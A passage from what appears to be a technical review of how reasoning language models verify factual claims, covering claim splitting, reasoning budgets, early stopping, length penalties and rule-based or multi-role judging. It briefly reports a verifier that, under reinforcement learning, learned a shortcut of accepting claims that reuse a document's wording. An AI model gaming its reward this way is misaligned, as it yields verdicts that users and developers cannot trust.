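| Labels supplied with the subclaims | All the evidence after each subclaim | Only the matching evidence after each subclaim |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.1 | 54.9 |
| Predicted by Qwen3-14B | 43.4 | 59.6 |
| Correct, from human annotators | 58.7 | 62.7 |

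The score rose clearly, to 62.7, only when the model had both matching evidence and correct labels. A verifier in use would not have those labels, which also reveal part of the answer, since a rumour with a false part is probably false. With all the evidence and the model's own predicted labels, the score dropped to 43.4, but the runs with predicted labels used fewer claims, so the scores are not strictly comparable.

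Akhter and colleagues also tested subclaims without labels on two other datasets. The score fell from 75.5 to 68.8 on MMM-Fact, where each claim has six to ten sources, and barely changed on COVID-Fact, where each has one. But their prompt repeated all the sources after every subclaim, which would have made the input much longer on MMM-Fact and could have caused part of the drop. Roy Dipta and Ferraro's prompt gives the evidence only once.

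### Questions that raise new doubts

The evidence on QuanTemp, the dataset of claims about quantities and times, is less favourable to splitting. In the thesis on adaptive decomposition, Chungkham had GPT-3.5-turbo write yes-or-no questions for each claim, then gave the judging model the questions and the evidence. The adaptive version splits only some claims, using a classifier to decide first how many questions each one needs. The figures are F1 scores in per cent.

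| Model | Questions | True | False | Conflicting | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | None | 41.2 | 66.7 | 30.6 | 46.2 |
| | All claims | 31.7 | 64.8 | 38.8 | 45.1 |
| | Adaptive | 35.9 | 67.8 | 39.4 | 47.7 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | None | 41.3 | 72.6 | 3.2 | 39.1 |
| | All claims | 41.9 | 71.9 | 25.4 | 46.4 |
| | Adaptive | 41.4 | 71.7 | 19.6 | 44.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | None | 39.4 | 58.8 | 28.8 | 42.3 |
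| | All claims | 40.4 | 60.2 | 29.3 | 43.3 |
| | Adaptive | 38.7 | 59.3 | 31.0 | 43.0 |

Splitting every claim into questions improved Llama-3.1 8B's verdicts on conflicting claims but worsened them on true ones. One conflicting claim says Donald Trump let federal contractors double the number of jobs they moved abroad in his first 18 months in office. Without questions, the model accepted the claim because the evidence described a lot of offshoring. With a question specifically about doubling, the model found that the evidence did not show an increase of that size.

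The same attention to detail led the model to misjudge a true claim, that a budget Senator Rand Paul proposed in 2011 "included a big cut in the CDC", the US public health agency. Given the questions, the model confirmed that Paul had proposed a budget and that it would cut the agency's funding by 20%. It then answered "conflicting" because the evidence did not show whether the cut ever took effect. The claim and the questions were only about the proposal, but the model seems to have taken one question, about "a significant reduction in the cdc's funding" in the proposed budget, to be about what happened later.

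Chungkham read 40 true claims that the model got wrong when it was given questions, and attributed 24 of the errors to overthinking caused by the questions and 12 to irrelevant evidence. The questions may not have caused all 24, because the model might have got some of those claims wrong without them. The questions also changed the evidence, because the system used them as extra search queries and divided the ten available passages among the claim and its questions. Some passages about the claim itself may have been left out as a result.

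DeepSeek-R1 7B, the only reasoning model in the comparison, gained about one point from questions, with small improvements for all three labels. On this evidence, the loss on true claims belongs to the Llama models. (A smaller Llama model that Chungkham had trained on QuanTemp also lost ground on true claims.)

Chungkham and colleagues later repeated the test with ten attempts by Llama-3.1 8B at each claim, and this time the losses were on conflicting claims. When a majority vote decided the verdict, the questions raised F1 on true claims from 34.9 to 37.5 but lowered it on conflicting claims from 35.1 to 32.3, and macro-F1 hardly changed. When a trained scorer picked one attempt instead (best-of-N selection), the questions lowered macro-F1 from 53.2 to 51.8, almost entirely because of conflicting claims.

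They attribute the loss to reasoning drift caused by questions about peripheral aspects of a claim, but do not report how many such cases there were. Another possible explanation is that the scorer may have been worse at rating attempts that work through a list of questions, because, according to the thesis, it learned only from reasoning written without them. That would explain why the overall loss appeared only when the scorer chose the verdict.

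### When splitting is worth its cost

Splitting a claim should help when its supported parts make an unsupported part easy to miss. *CREDENCE* (2026) describes how strong evidence for two parts of a claim can outweigh a contradiction in the third, leading a model to accept the whole claim. An error analysis in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found the same pattern in claims the system had failed to split. Both accounts concern false acceptances, where Roy Dipta and Ferraro found most of their gain.

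How the system combines its verdicts on the parts also matters. *CREDENCE* describes its rule inconsistently, once as a majority vote and once as a rule that a single refuted part refutes the whole claim. Under a majority vote, two supported parts would outvote the false one, and the system would make the same mistake as before.

Hu, Long and Wang (2025), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, compared three ways of splitting claims into statements. Their system searched for evidence on each statement, scored each one separately and combined the scores. On WiCE, AlignScore, a weak verifier, had a balanced accuracy of 54.8% without splitting and between 52.2% and 56.9% with it, depending on the method. The accuracy of MiniCheck-7B, a much stronger verifier, fell from 80.0% to between 71.1% and 76.8%.

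They explain the difference as a trade-off. A statement with a single fact is easier to judge, but each additional statement may be badly worded or bring in misleading evidence. In simplified notation,

gain from splitting = A(parts) × (1 − E) − A(whole) × (1 − e),

where A is the verifier's accuracy, E is the chance of an error from splitting the claim and searching for evidence on every part, and e is the chance of a search error for the whole claim. Suppose E is 15% and e is 5%. A weak verifier whose accuracy rises from 60% on whole claims to 75% on parts gains

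0.75 × 0.85 − 0.60 × 0.95 ≈ +6.8 points.

A strong verifier that improves only from 85% to 90% loses about 4.3 points. These numbers are invented, and Hu, Long and Wang did not measure E or e, but the formula suggests one reason why Roy Dipta and Ferraro had better results on WiCE. They supplied the evidence, so extra questions could not add search errors, and a single model judged the whole claim.

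Hu, Long and Wang also joined one to nine sentences from chatbot answers and had GPT-4o split each text into a fixed number of statements, which they varied. For a single sentence, F1 was 0.94 without splitting and fell to 0.85 with nine statements. For nine sentences, F1 rose from 0.62 without splitting to 0.73 with six statements, then fell back to 0.62 with nine. At every length, the best number of statements was no higher than the number of sentences.

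By that standard, twenty questions about a one-sentence BioNLI claim would be far too many. The comparison is loose, because Hu, Long and Wang didn't test questions or reasoning models, and a model that reads a list of questions doesn't have to give a separate verdict on each.

Splitting a claim can also introduce errors. Hu, Long and Wang looked at claims that their system judged correctly when whole but wrongly once split, and found statements that left out context, used vague references, repeated one another or changed the meaning. Having GPT-4o find and correct such faults raised GPT-4o-mini's balanced accuracy on one dataset from 57.9% to 67.0%, slightly above the 65.3% it had scored without splitting.

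However, splitting does not always go wrong. *VetScore* (2026) reports a manual check of 120 passages from answers to veterinary questions. Eleven had been split incorrectly, mostly in minor ways, and correcting them hardly changed the scores.

Strong general models may gain nothing from splitting a claim, even when they have the right document. *MiniCheck* (2024) required every part of a claim to pass and found almost no change for GPT-4 and mixed results for specialised verifiers. Splitting also made verification take two to four times as much computation, so *MiniCheck* advises against it unless it clearly improves accuracy.

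### Splitting only some claims

If questions help with some claims and hurt with others, a system could ask them only where they are likely to help. Chungkham's adaptive version estimates how complex each claim is. To create training examples, a language model first judges a claim without questions. If the verdict is wrong, the model tries again with one question, then two, and so on. Claims it gets right without questions count as simple, those that need one question form a middle group, and all others count as complex. A classifier learns to recognise these groups and uses them to decide whether a new claim gets no questions, one, or several.

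This definition of complexity is rough. Each extra question gives the model another chance to reach the right verdict by luck, because its output varies between attempts. The complex group also includes both claims that the model solved using several questions and claims that it never solved, and there is no evidence that questions help with the unsolved claims.

Llama-3.1 8B still did better with the adaptive version than with either fixed policy. Its macro-F1 was 47.7, compared with 46.2 without questions and 45.1 with questions for every claim. It kept its gain on conflicting claims and recovered about half of its loss on true ones. GPT-3.5-turbo and DeepSeek-R1 7B both did slightly better with questions for every claim than with the adaptive version.

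Choosing the right claims to ask questions about could bring a larger gain. When Chungkham used the correct labels to ask questions only about conflicting claims, Llama's macro-F1 rose to 52.9. A real system could not do this because it would have to know the verdict in advance. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) takes a related approach, adjusting how finely it splits each claim on the grounds that a fixed policy works poorly when claims contain different numbers of facts.

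A claim's complexity may be the wrong basis for deciding whether to split it into questions when the error is in a date. The claim that Harwick Council closed the footbridge on 14 March contains one event and one date, so an adaptive system would probably treat it as simple and pass it to the judge without questions. The judge would then have no question directing it to the date.

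## Limiting or stopping the reasoning

Cutting the reasoning short should preserve a right verdict that the model would later abandon, but it also stops the model from correcting a wrong one. A length limit therefore raises accuracy only if it saves more right verdicts than it prevents.

### A short rationale

The verifier in *ThinknCheck* is a one-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma3 that writes a brief rationale and then a verdict. The researchers trained it on rationales from GPT-4o-mini, which they had told to give a "clear, but short description" of its reasoning. They rejected DeepSeek-R1's traces as too wordy. They trained a second version on the same claims to give only the verdict. The scores are balanced accuracy, in per cent, on LLMAggreFact, which combines several verification datasets, and on SciFact, a set of scientific claims.

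| Model | LLMAggreFact | SciFact |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma3 1B before training, verdict only | 55.7 | not reported |
| Gemma3 1B before training, step by step | 51.4 | not reported |
| Trained, verdict only | 57.5 | 21.7 |
| Trained, short rationale first | 78.1 | 64.7 |
| MiniCheck-7B, verdict only | 77.4 | 50.0 |

The rationale appears to add 20.6 points on LLMAggreFact, but the verdict-only version it is compared with is suspiciously weak. Training raised that version's score only 1.8 points above the original model's. AlignScore, a verifier with about a third as many parameters, scored 70.4% without writing any reasoning. On SciFact, the verdict-only version scored far below the 50% expected from guessing, and reversing all its answers would have raised its score to 78.3%. Perhaps the training went wrong, or many of its answers were unreadable and counted as errors. A rationale also gives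 a model much more text to learn from than a yes or no, so some of the benefit may come from better training.

The original Gemma3, a small model, did worse when told to reason step by step. No version learned to write long traces, so the experiment only compares a short rationale with none. The results support letting a small verifier write a short rationale before its verdict, but they cannot show that doing so avoids errors a long trace would cause.

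### Reasoning on or off

DeVerna, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that the US fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had rated on a six-point scale. At first the models received only the claim and the name of whoever made it. Where reasoning models beat comparable ordinary models, they scored an average of 0.06 higher on macro-F1, which ranges from 0 to 1. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scored 0.03 lower than the ordinary Gemini 2.0 Flash.

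Evidence made a much larger difference. When the models also received summaries of PolitiFact articles, their macro-F1 rose by 233% on average, and GPT-4o's reached 0.90. DeVerna and colleagues conclude that the models are limited mainly by access to the right information, not by how they reason about it.

Their experiment doesn't quite establish that. Each summary ended with PolitiFact's own verdict, and the search placed the matching article among the first six results for 98% of claims. A model could therefore score well by finding the right summary and copying the verdict. Without the summaries, most of the models had no evidence, so comparing reasoning models with ordinary ones mainly tested what they remembered. Neither condition shows whether reasoning helps a model judge a document that does not contain the verdict.

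A cleaner comparison uses one model with its reasoning mode on and off. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) made this comparison on the entrance exam for US law schools. On an official test of 77 questions, reasoning corrected four of GPT-5's errors and six of Claude Opus 4's, and neither model lost a right answer. The test is small, though, so occasional harm could go undetected. If reasoning made 4% of right answers wrong, a model that started with about 70 right answers would still lose none roughly one time in twenty.

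On a larger set of 1,037 questions, reasoning raised Claude Opus 4's score by 3.9 points in logical reasoning but only 0.2 points in reading comprehension. Reading comprehension is closer to claim verification, because the answer has to come from a passage. However, the 0.2-point gain is a net figure, so reasoning may have corrected some answers and made others wrong.

*Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) tested Qwen3 models of several sizes on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, and counted separately the wrong answers that reasoning corrected and the right answers that it overturned. Both kinds of change occurred, which suggests that switching reasoning off would preserve some right answers but leave some wrong ones uncorrected.

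Some errors persist whether reasoning is on or off. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) measured how much different sources swayed three Claude models and Qwen3-32B, the model that rejected the WiCE claim. In both modes, sources with impossible statistics had almost the same influence as sources with valid ones. If a model confuses publication dates with event dates just as often with reasoning off, shortening its trace will save compute but won't reduce the error rate.

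Reasoning can also change how a model interprets ordinary words. In *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026), most of the tested models read "some", "or", or both more literally when they reasoned. Suppose the Harwick article said that engineers had found cracks in "some of the cables", and the claim was that other cables were sound. People usually take "some" to mean "some but not all", so a quick reader would accept the claim. A model that reasons may notice that "some" does not strictly rule out "all" and reject the claim. The labelling guideline would determine which verdict counts as an error.

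### Reasoning budgets

*When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026) describes budget forcing, the simplest way to enforce a reasoning budget. When the model reaches the limit, the system inserts the end-of-reasoning marker, followed by "Final Answer:", and the model completes the line. Many commercial models instead offer settings such as low, medium and high effort, which influence the length of the reasoning but don't set it exactly.

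A reasoning budget must be large enough for the model to finish. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) tested 14 models on factual questions at different budgets. Gemini 2.5 improved with more reasoning, mainly because it often failed to finish at low budgets. Most of the other models gained little or nothing. GPT-5's score on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, stayed around 52% even when the model wrote ten times as many reasoning tokens.

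*Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) reports the effect of cutting finished traces short. Accuracy hardly changed when the models had the first three-quarters of each trace, but they kept only about half of their right answers when they had just the first quarter. More of the originally wrong answers became right as the traces got shorter, which the paper presents as evidence that cutting reduces overthinking. But a second attempt at full length would also have corrected some of them, because an answer that is already wrong can only stay wrong or improve.

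Several 2026 studies compare effort settings on tasks related to claim verification, with newer models:

- In *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), models had to tell whether a legal citation supports the statement it accompanies. High effort helped GPT-5.4, raising its recall to 59.8% on one dataset and 82.0% on another, with false positive rates of 13.1% and 14.4%.
- *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026) scored how well models tied their statements to evidence in material such as video. On one benchmark, Gemini-3-Flash fell from 69.7 with minimal effort to 64.4 with high effort, while the stronger Gemini-3-Pro gained 6.1 points between low and high.
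- *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5* (2026) had the model supply references for 1,000 papers. More of the references proved verifiable with high effort, possibly because the model chose better-known publications.

Only Gemini-3-Flash did worse with more effort. In the GPT-5.5 study, papers whose reasoning summaries described more caution or checking did not consistently have better references. A developer who sets a budget by how careful the traces sound could therefore choose badly. None of the three studies tested a model on claims like those in WiCE or included the models released in late 2026.

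### Stopping when the verdict settles

A fixed budget sets the same reasoning limit for every claim. With an early-stopping rule, the length can vary because the model gives provisional verdicts as it reasons, and these are used to decide when to stop.

1. The model reasons until the next checkpoint, for example every 128 tokens.
2. The system forces a verdict from a copy of the trace, as in the checkpoint tests, and records it with the probability the model gives it.
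3. If the last three verdicts agree and the latest has a probability of at least 90%, the system stops and returns that verdict.
4. Otherwise, it discards the copy and the model continues the original trace.
5. If the trace ends before the rule applies, the system returns the final verdict.

The article supports the claim that Harwick Council closed the footbridge on 14 March 2023, but the model has to work out the date of "Tuesday" to confirm it. These are two invented runs by the same model, each 600 tokens long.

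| Reasoning tokens | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not supported, 55% | Not supported, 90% |
| 128 | Supported, 84% | Not supported, 92% |
| 256 | Supported, 93% | Not supported, 94% (rule stops here) |
| 384 | Supported, 95% (rule stops here) | Supported, 88% |
| 512 | Supported, 71% | Supported, 96% |
| 600, end of trace | Not supported, 86% | Supported, 97% |

In the first run, the model works out the date early but later raises the publication date as a possible problem. The rule stops it in time to prevent a false rejection. In the second run, the model first confuses the two dates and corrects the mistake only after 256 tokens. The rule causes a false rejection by stopping the model before this correction.

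Requiring four agreeing verdicts would reverse both outcomes. The first run would continue to the wrong verdict, because the model's confidence has already dropped below 90% by the fourth "supported". The second would continue to the right one. Without that change, both runs stop on the same evidence, three confident verdicts in a row.

Agreement is also weak evidence when there are only two labels, because three guesses would match a quarter of the time.

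### What early stopping gains and loses

*When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (Dong, Qin and Shah, 2026) includes a sequence of provisional answers from Qwen3-32B. The model was asked how old Allen will be in ten years, given that he is the older of two people whose ages are in the ratio 7:11 and add up to 162. It reasoned for 1,060 tokens, and its answers at seven checkpoints were 99, 99, 112, 119, 109, 109 and 109. The correct answer is 109.

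A rule that stopped after two matching answers would have returned 99 after 128 tokens. That is Allen's present age, but the question asks about a different date, so the mistake resembles the publication-date error. A rule that waited for three matching answers would have given the right answer, but only after 1,024 tokens, so it would have saved almost no tokens.

Dong and colleagues call a question lost if full reasoning answers it correctly and the stopped model does not. The reverse also happens, when stopping catches a right answer that the model would have abandoned. The difference in accuracy is

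accuracy with full reasoning − accuracy with stopping = share lost − share rescued.

The questions rescued by stopping early are the ones relevant to harmful overthinking. Dong and colleagues trained a classifier to decide when to stop, using the model's confidence, the agreement between its answers, the length so far and the frequency of words such as "wait". They set the classifier's threshold so that, with 95% confidence, it would lose no more than 5% of questions. On two sets of mathematics problems, this reduced the tokens used by Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B by 25% to 51%, but accuracy fell by 2.4 to 2.9 points.

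The share of lost questions averaged no more than 3.6% in any setting, so stopping rescued at most about 1.2% of the mathematics questions (3.6 − 2.4). On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, accuracy fell by 1.6 to 2.7 points. Overall, the method saved computation but slightly reduced accuracy.

Training did little to teach the classifier to find cases where stopping would save a correct answer. Stopping counted as safe whenever full reasoning would end in a wrong answer, even if the provisional answer was wrong too. A classifier for harmful overthinking would have the harder task of learning to stop while the answer is right but about to change. Such cases are rare, and Zhou and colleagues found too few to test a detector properly.

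Dong and colleagues also tried simpler rules that stop on one signal, such as confidence or agreement, but these did worse. In 13 of 15 combinations of model and task, the best of four such rules saved fewer tokens than cutting every trace at the same length. Models are sometimes confident in wrong answers, so a rule based on confidence has to be very strict to keep losses below 5%, and then it rarely stops a trace early. *Efficient Test-Time Scaling via Temporal Reasoning Aggregation* (2026) found that stopping at the first confident step gave an accuracy of 0.44 on hard mathematics problems, compared with 0.55 for full reasoning. The paper's own method combines confidence and agreement over several recent steps.

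Other systems decide when to stop without comparing a series of answers. In *When Is Thinking Enough?*, the model assesses whether its reasoning so far is sufficient each time it writes a word that signals reconsideration. A model that had confused the two dates might well judge its reasoning sufficient, while an overly strict model might never do so. *TERMINATOR* (2026) trains a classifier on the model's internal activity to predict where the final answer first appears. The paper cautions that on harder problems the model may need the reasoning after that point to correct itself.

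*Reasoning Theater* (2026) also reads internal activity, and provides the most encouraging evidence that reasoning can be shortened for easy claims. On a question about the meaning of "New World Order", its detector predicted the model's final answer with high confidence from the first step, while the model was still writing that it needed to recall the term. If matching a claim to a sentence works like recalling a term, much of the trace may be unnecessary, although an answer the model settles on immediately can also be wrong.

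The result for stopping at a single confident step and Zhou and colleagues' estimate of what perfect stopping could gain both come only from mathematics. Dong and colleagues used three sets of mathematics problems and two multiple-choice exams, MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond. *Reasoning Theater* used multiple-choice questions from MMLU and GPQA. None of these studies had a model judge a claim against a document.

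A developer also cannot safely tune a stopping rule on mathematics and then use it to judge claims. When Dong and colleagues moved rules from one task to another, losses exceeded the 5% limit in 18 of 44 pairs. Resetting the threshold on the new task brought losses back under the limit, but doing this for claims requires labelled examples.

### Penalising length in training

Developers can also train a model to write less. In reinforcement learning, they subtract a charge for length from the reward for a right answer:

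reward = (1 if the verdict is right, otherwise 0) − λ × number of reasoning tokens.

Suppose λ is 0.0001, so that every 1,000 tokens reduce the reward by 0.1. On a hard claim, the model is right 70% of the time after 500 tokens and 90% of the time after 3,000. The average reward is 0.65 for the short trace and 0.60 for the long one, so the training favours the short trace even though it produces three times as many errors.

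Imbalanced labels make the problem worse. If 80% of the training claims are unsupported, a model that rejects everything without reasoning earns 0.80. A model that reasons for 1,000 tokens and is right 88% of the time earns 0.78 after the length penalty. Training with the penalty would then push the model to reject every true claim, which is the error the penalty was supposed to prevent.

Giving more weight to the rarer label would help, but a verifier rewarded for its verdicts can still learn shortcuts. *ThinknCheck* trained its verifier further with a reward weighted this way and no length penalty. Balanced accuracy fell from 78.1% to 74.2%, and the verifier increasingly accepted claims because they reused the document's wording.

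According to *Budget Internalization* (2026), a fixed limit on reasoning during training improves accuracy within that limit but reduces the benefit of longer reasoning later. Developers can also shorten reasoning without using rewards by choosing shorter examples for the model to imitate, as Wang and colleagues did with rationales about news articles.

### Easy and hard questions together

A method that shortens reasoning on easy questions may also shorten it on hard ones. *OptimalThinkingBench* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 33 models on both. The easy part has 1,460 questions, such as how many centimetres long a one-metre steel rod is. The hard part has 550 puzzles and other reasoning problems, and 60 competition mathematics problems. These are the accuracies of four models with reasoning off and on.

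| Model | Easy: off | Easy: on | Hard: off | Hard: on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 89.0% | 93.8% | 6.9% | 29.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 95.9% | 98.1% | 14.0% | 47.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 96.9% | 98.3% | 18.9% | 55.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.4% | 99.3% | 32.1% | 58.3% |

The gap on the hard part comes partly from task selection, because Aggarwal and colleagues kept only tasks on which a small model with reasoning beat a much larger one without it. Selection on the easy part favored answering without reasoning, because most questions were kept only if Llama-4-Maverick, a non-reasoning model, answered them correctly eight times out of eight. All four models were still more accurate on the easy questions with reasoning on, so although they often wrote more than 1,000 unnecessary tokens, on balance the overthinking did not reduce their accuracy.

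Aggarwal and colleagues then tested five methods for shortening the reasoning. L1 and AdaptThink use rewards that depend on length, and AdaptThink teaches a model to skip reasoning on easy questions. VeriThinker trains a model to check solutions, and model merging combines the weights of two models that write at different lengths. The fifth, SB-DS, cut the most tokens. Changes in accuracy are in percentage points.

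| Method and original model | Tokens on easy questions | Easy accuracy | Hard accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriThinker, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | −41% | +0.4 | −4.2 |
| SB-DS, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | −91% | −9.3 | −9.1 |
| L1, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | −12% | −0.4 | −1.8 |
| AdaptThink, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | −82% | −0.7 | +1.8 |
| Model merging, Qwen3-8B | −36% | −0.5 | −1.2 |
| L1, Qwen3-8B | −45% | −0.6 | −13.1 |

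L1 reduced Qwen3-8B's right answers on hard questions by more than a quarter. AdaptThink is the only method that improved accuracy on hard questions, but the 60 competition problems count for half of that score, so a change in the result on two of them moves it by 1.7 points. It also saved only 37% of tokens outside mathematics, compared with 82% in mathematics. Accuracy on easy questions fell in five of the six rows and barely rose in the other, so there is no sign that shorter reasoning prevented errors there.

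A router is meant to avoid the trade-off by sending easy questions to a model with reasoning off and hard ones to the same model with reasoning on. Averaged across the Qwen3 models, a trained router scored 41.7% on the hard part, compared with 45.9% when reasoning was always on. It also lost 1.1 points on the easy part. In claim verification, a router would have to identify hard claims before they are compared with the evidence.

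The gentlest method was an instruction not to overthink. It shortened the Qwen3 models' reasoning on easy questions by 23% without changing their accuracy, but lowered their accuracy on hard questions by 1.1 points. An instruction to think step by step lengthened the reasoning on easy questions by 10% and slightly lowered accuracy on them.

Harmful overthinking did occur on some easy questions. Aggarwal and colleagues generated 128 responses per model to find questions on which reasoning reliably made a difference. In three of the examples they print, the models first identified the right answer, then introduced conflicting information or faulty reasoning and ended with a wrong one. They don't report how many such questions there were. In the four models above, reasoning must have corrected more answers to easy questions than it spoiled, so switching it off for every question would have left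 fewer right answers.

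## Adding rules and further reviewers around the judge

Developers can also leave a model's reasoning alone and check its verdict afterwards. They can require citations, apply fixed rules, add more models as reviewers, or let a person correct the trace. These checks are also fallible and can turn a right verdict into a wrong one.

### Where a system loses the right verdict

*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* divides a fact-checking system into four stages. Retrieval finds passages that may be relevant to the claim, and search control determines what to look for and when to stop. In the judgement stage, a language model reads up to eight passages and gives a verdict. Validation then applies fixed rules to that verdict before the system returns it.

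The researchers followed 293 claims through these stages: 100 from FEVER, 93 from FEVER 2.0 (a sequel with claims written to make verifiers fail) and 100 from AVeriTeC. The judge was a nine-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 model. At first the system searched small collections built from the evidence that human annotators had used, so almost any search would succeed. A single search gave the judge all the evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. More elaborate search procedures used two to nine times as many model calls but did not consistently improve accuracy.

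Even so, 34 claims with the correct label "supported" or "refuted" received the final verdict "not enough information". The judge had the complete evidence for 33 of them. It abstained on 15 of those 33, and on the other 18 it gave a different verdict, which a validation rule then changed to "not enough information".

Many of the judge's abstentions were on claims where the annotators had accepted an inference and the passage contained no explicit statement. One passage described *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* as science fiction, and the judge did not take this to refute the claim that it is a horror film. That caution is defensible, since a film can belong to two genres. The annotators counted four other claims as refuted because they came from satirical or fabricated news, but the judge abstained on the grounds that the passages did not address the event itself. These descriptions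 come from Claude, which sorted the cases for the researchers, and no independent reader checked them. Nothing shows that the judge had reached the right verdict earlier, so these cases are evidence of strictness rather than harmful overthinking.

When the system had to search all of Wikipedia or thousands of archived web pages, accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points, and evidence was missing in many more of the errors.

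### Four rules for a verdict

The judge reports which passages it relied on, whether each one supports or refutes the claim, and how much of the claim they cover. The validation rules compare the verdict with these reports.

- **Stance alignment:** a verdict of "supported" or "refuted" needs at least one passage that the judge marked the same way, with a confidence of at least 0.6.
- **Coverage:** a verdict of "supported" needs the judge to report that the evidence covers everything in the claim.
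- **Conflict declaration:** the judge must answer "conflicting evidence" when it has marked passages on both sides, and only then.
- **Attribution review:** if the claim contains a reporting word such as "said" or "announced", a second model call checks whether the cited passages establish who said what, and when.

A verdict that fails a rule becomes "not enough information". Here is what happened to the 24 verdicts that the rules changed.

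| Rule | Verdicts changed | Right before, wrong after | Wrong before, right after | Wrong both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stance alignment | 9 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Coverage | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Conflict declaration | 5 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Attribution review | 10 | 7 | 1 | 2 |

On AVeriTeC, the rules reduced correct verdicts from 71 to 65 out of 100. A system that always answered "refuted" would have gotten 66 correct. On the two Wikipedia datasets together, the rules gained one correct verdict.

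The attribution review, which was meant to check the timing of statements, caused most of the harm. It ran on a claim that 35% of Nigeria's revenue "goes to states" because it misread "states" as a reporting verb. It also ran on a claim that Milwaukee County's first coronavirus case "had been declared" by 11 March 2020. The judge had correctly refuted that claim using a passage reporting no confirmed cases on that date, but the review blocked the refutation. In another case, it blocked a correct refutation that relied on the order of events.

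How much harm the rules do also depends on the dataset's labels. Eight of the ten correct verdicts they removed were refutations. In a two-label dataset such as WiCE, "refuted" and "not enough information" both count as "not supported", so those eight changes would do no harm. Only the other two would be errors, both of them false rejections. But the rules cannot correct a false rejection, because they can only turn a verdict into an abstention.

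The rules' effect also varies from model to model. When ten models judged identical passages with every rule except the attribution review applied, the net result ranged from four right verdicts gained to fifteen lost. The model that lost fifteen often answered "supported" while reporting that the evidence covered only part of the claim.

### When the reasoning and the verdict disagree

One FEVER claim states that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The error arose in four steps.

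1. The search found a sentence saying that the holiday honours exactly those contributions.
2. The judge marked the sentence as refuting the claim, and its written reasoning concluded that the claim was refuted.
3. In the field for the verdict, however, the judge put "supported".
4. The stance rule found no supporting passage behind that verdict and changed it to "not enough information".

In five of the 18 overridden verdicts, the search and the written reasoning were both right but the final answer was wrong. In all five, the system would have reached the correct label by taking its verdict from the judge's marks on the passages.

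As in the study of reasoning drift, the prompt requires the verdict before the reasoning, so the judge probably chose "supported" first and then reasoned its way to the right answer. This kind of error isn't overthinking, and asking for the reasoning first might have prevented the mistake.

The verdict can also be right when the written rationale is wrong. *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026) describes a case in which GPT-5-mini rejected a correct assessment in its rationale but accepted it in its verdict. A rule that favored the rationale over the verdict would have introduced an error in this case.

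A further test on 714 Wikipedia claims came closer to showing overthinking. In 38 replies, the judge reached the output limit before it finished reasoning about its verdict, and the researchers counted all 38 as errors. If they had accepted the verdict stated at the start of each reply, 14 would have been correct.

### More roles or a larger model

In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, the same research group (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) then removed search from the comparison by giving every system the same passages for 300 AVeriTeC claims. The passages mixed the annotators' evidence with material written for other claims. The researchers tried larger judges, a majority vote of five readings with the passages reordered, and a multi-role procedure they call a Tribunal.

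1. An advocate and a challenger each propose findings for or against the claim, with exact quotations.
2. A program checks that the quotations appear in the passages.
3. An auditor reads each quotation without knowing which side it is supposed to help, and decides whether it establishes the claim, contradicts it or does neither.
4. The program accepts a finding if the auditor's reading matches the proposal and the finding passes some further rules. It then derives the verdict, or abstains if no finding survives.

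These are the numbers of right verdicts by correct label, counting the Tribunal's abstentions as "not enough information".

| System | Supported (105) | Refuted (105) | Not enough information (45) | Conflicting (45) | Total (300) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen judge, 9B | 72 | 74 | 33 | 7 | 186 |
| Vote of five, 9B | 74 | 83 | 33 | 6 | 196 |
| Qwen judge, 27B | 44 | 73 | 38 | 1 | 156 |
| Gemma judge, 31B | 44 | 76 | 36 | 1 | 157 |
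| Nemotron judge, 30B | 19 | 38 | 42 | 0 | 99 |
| Tribunal, 9B in every role | 69 | 61 | 34 | 0 | 164 |
| Tribunal, 27B in every role | 50 | 71 | 35 | 0 | 156 |
| Tribunal, 27B with a 9B auditor | 64 | 62 | 35 | 0 | 161 |

The 27B Qwen judge did worse than the 9B judge mainly because it accepted far fewer supported claims. One of these claims named two men who were jailed for eight months after throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the attack and the sentences but did not name the men. The 9B judge treated this as a minor gap and accepted the claim, while the 27B judge labeled it "not enough information". The prompt requires evidence for the whole claim, so the larger judge followed it more literally. The researchers had developed the prompt with the 9B model, and a different prompt might have reduced the difference between the judges.

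Long reasoning cannot explain this strictness, because Pavlíček and colleagues switched off reasoning output for every model. The experiment measured overall accuracy and provides no direct evidence about overthinking.

The Tribunal's results depended mostly on the auditor. Switching the proposing roles between the 9B and 27B models made a right verdict wrong or a wrong one right on 8% to 10% of claims, while switching the auditor did so on 19% to 20%. A strict auditor rejects much of what the other roles propose, so adding roles doesn't protect a true claim from a wrong verdict.

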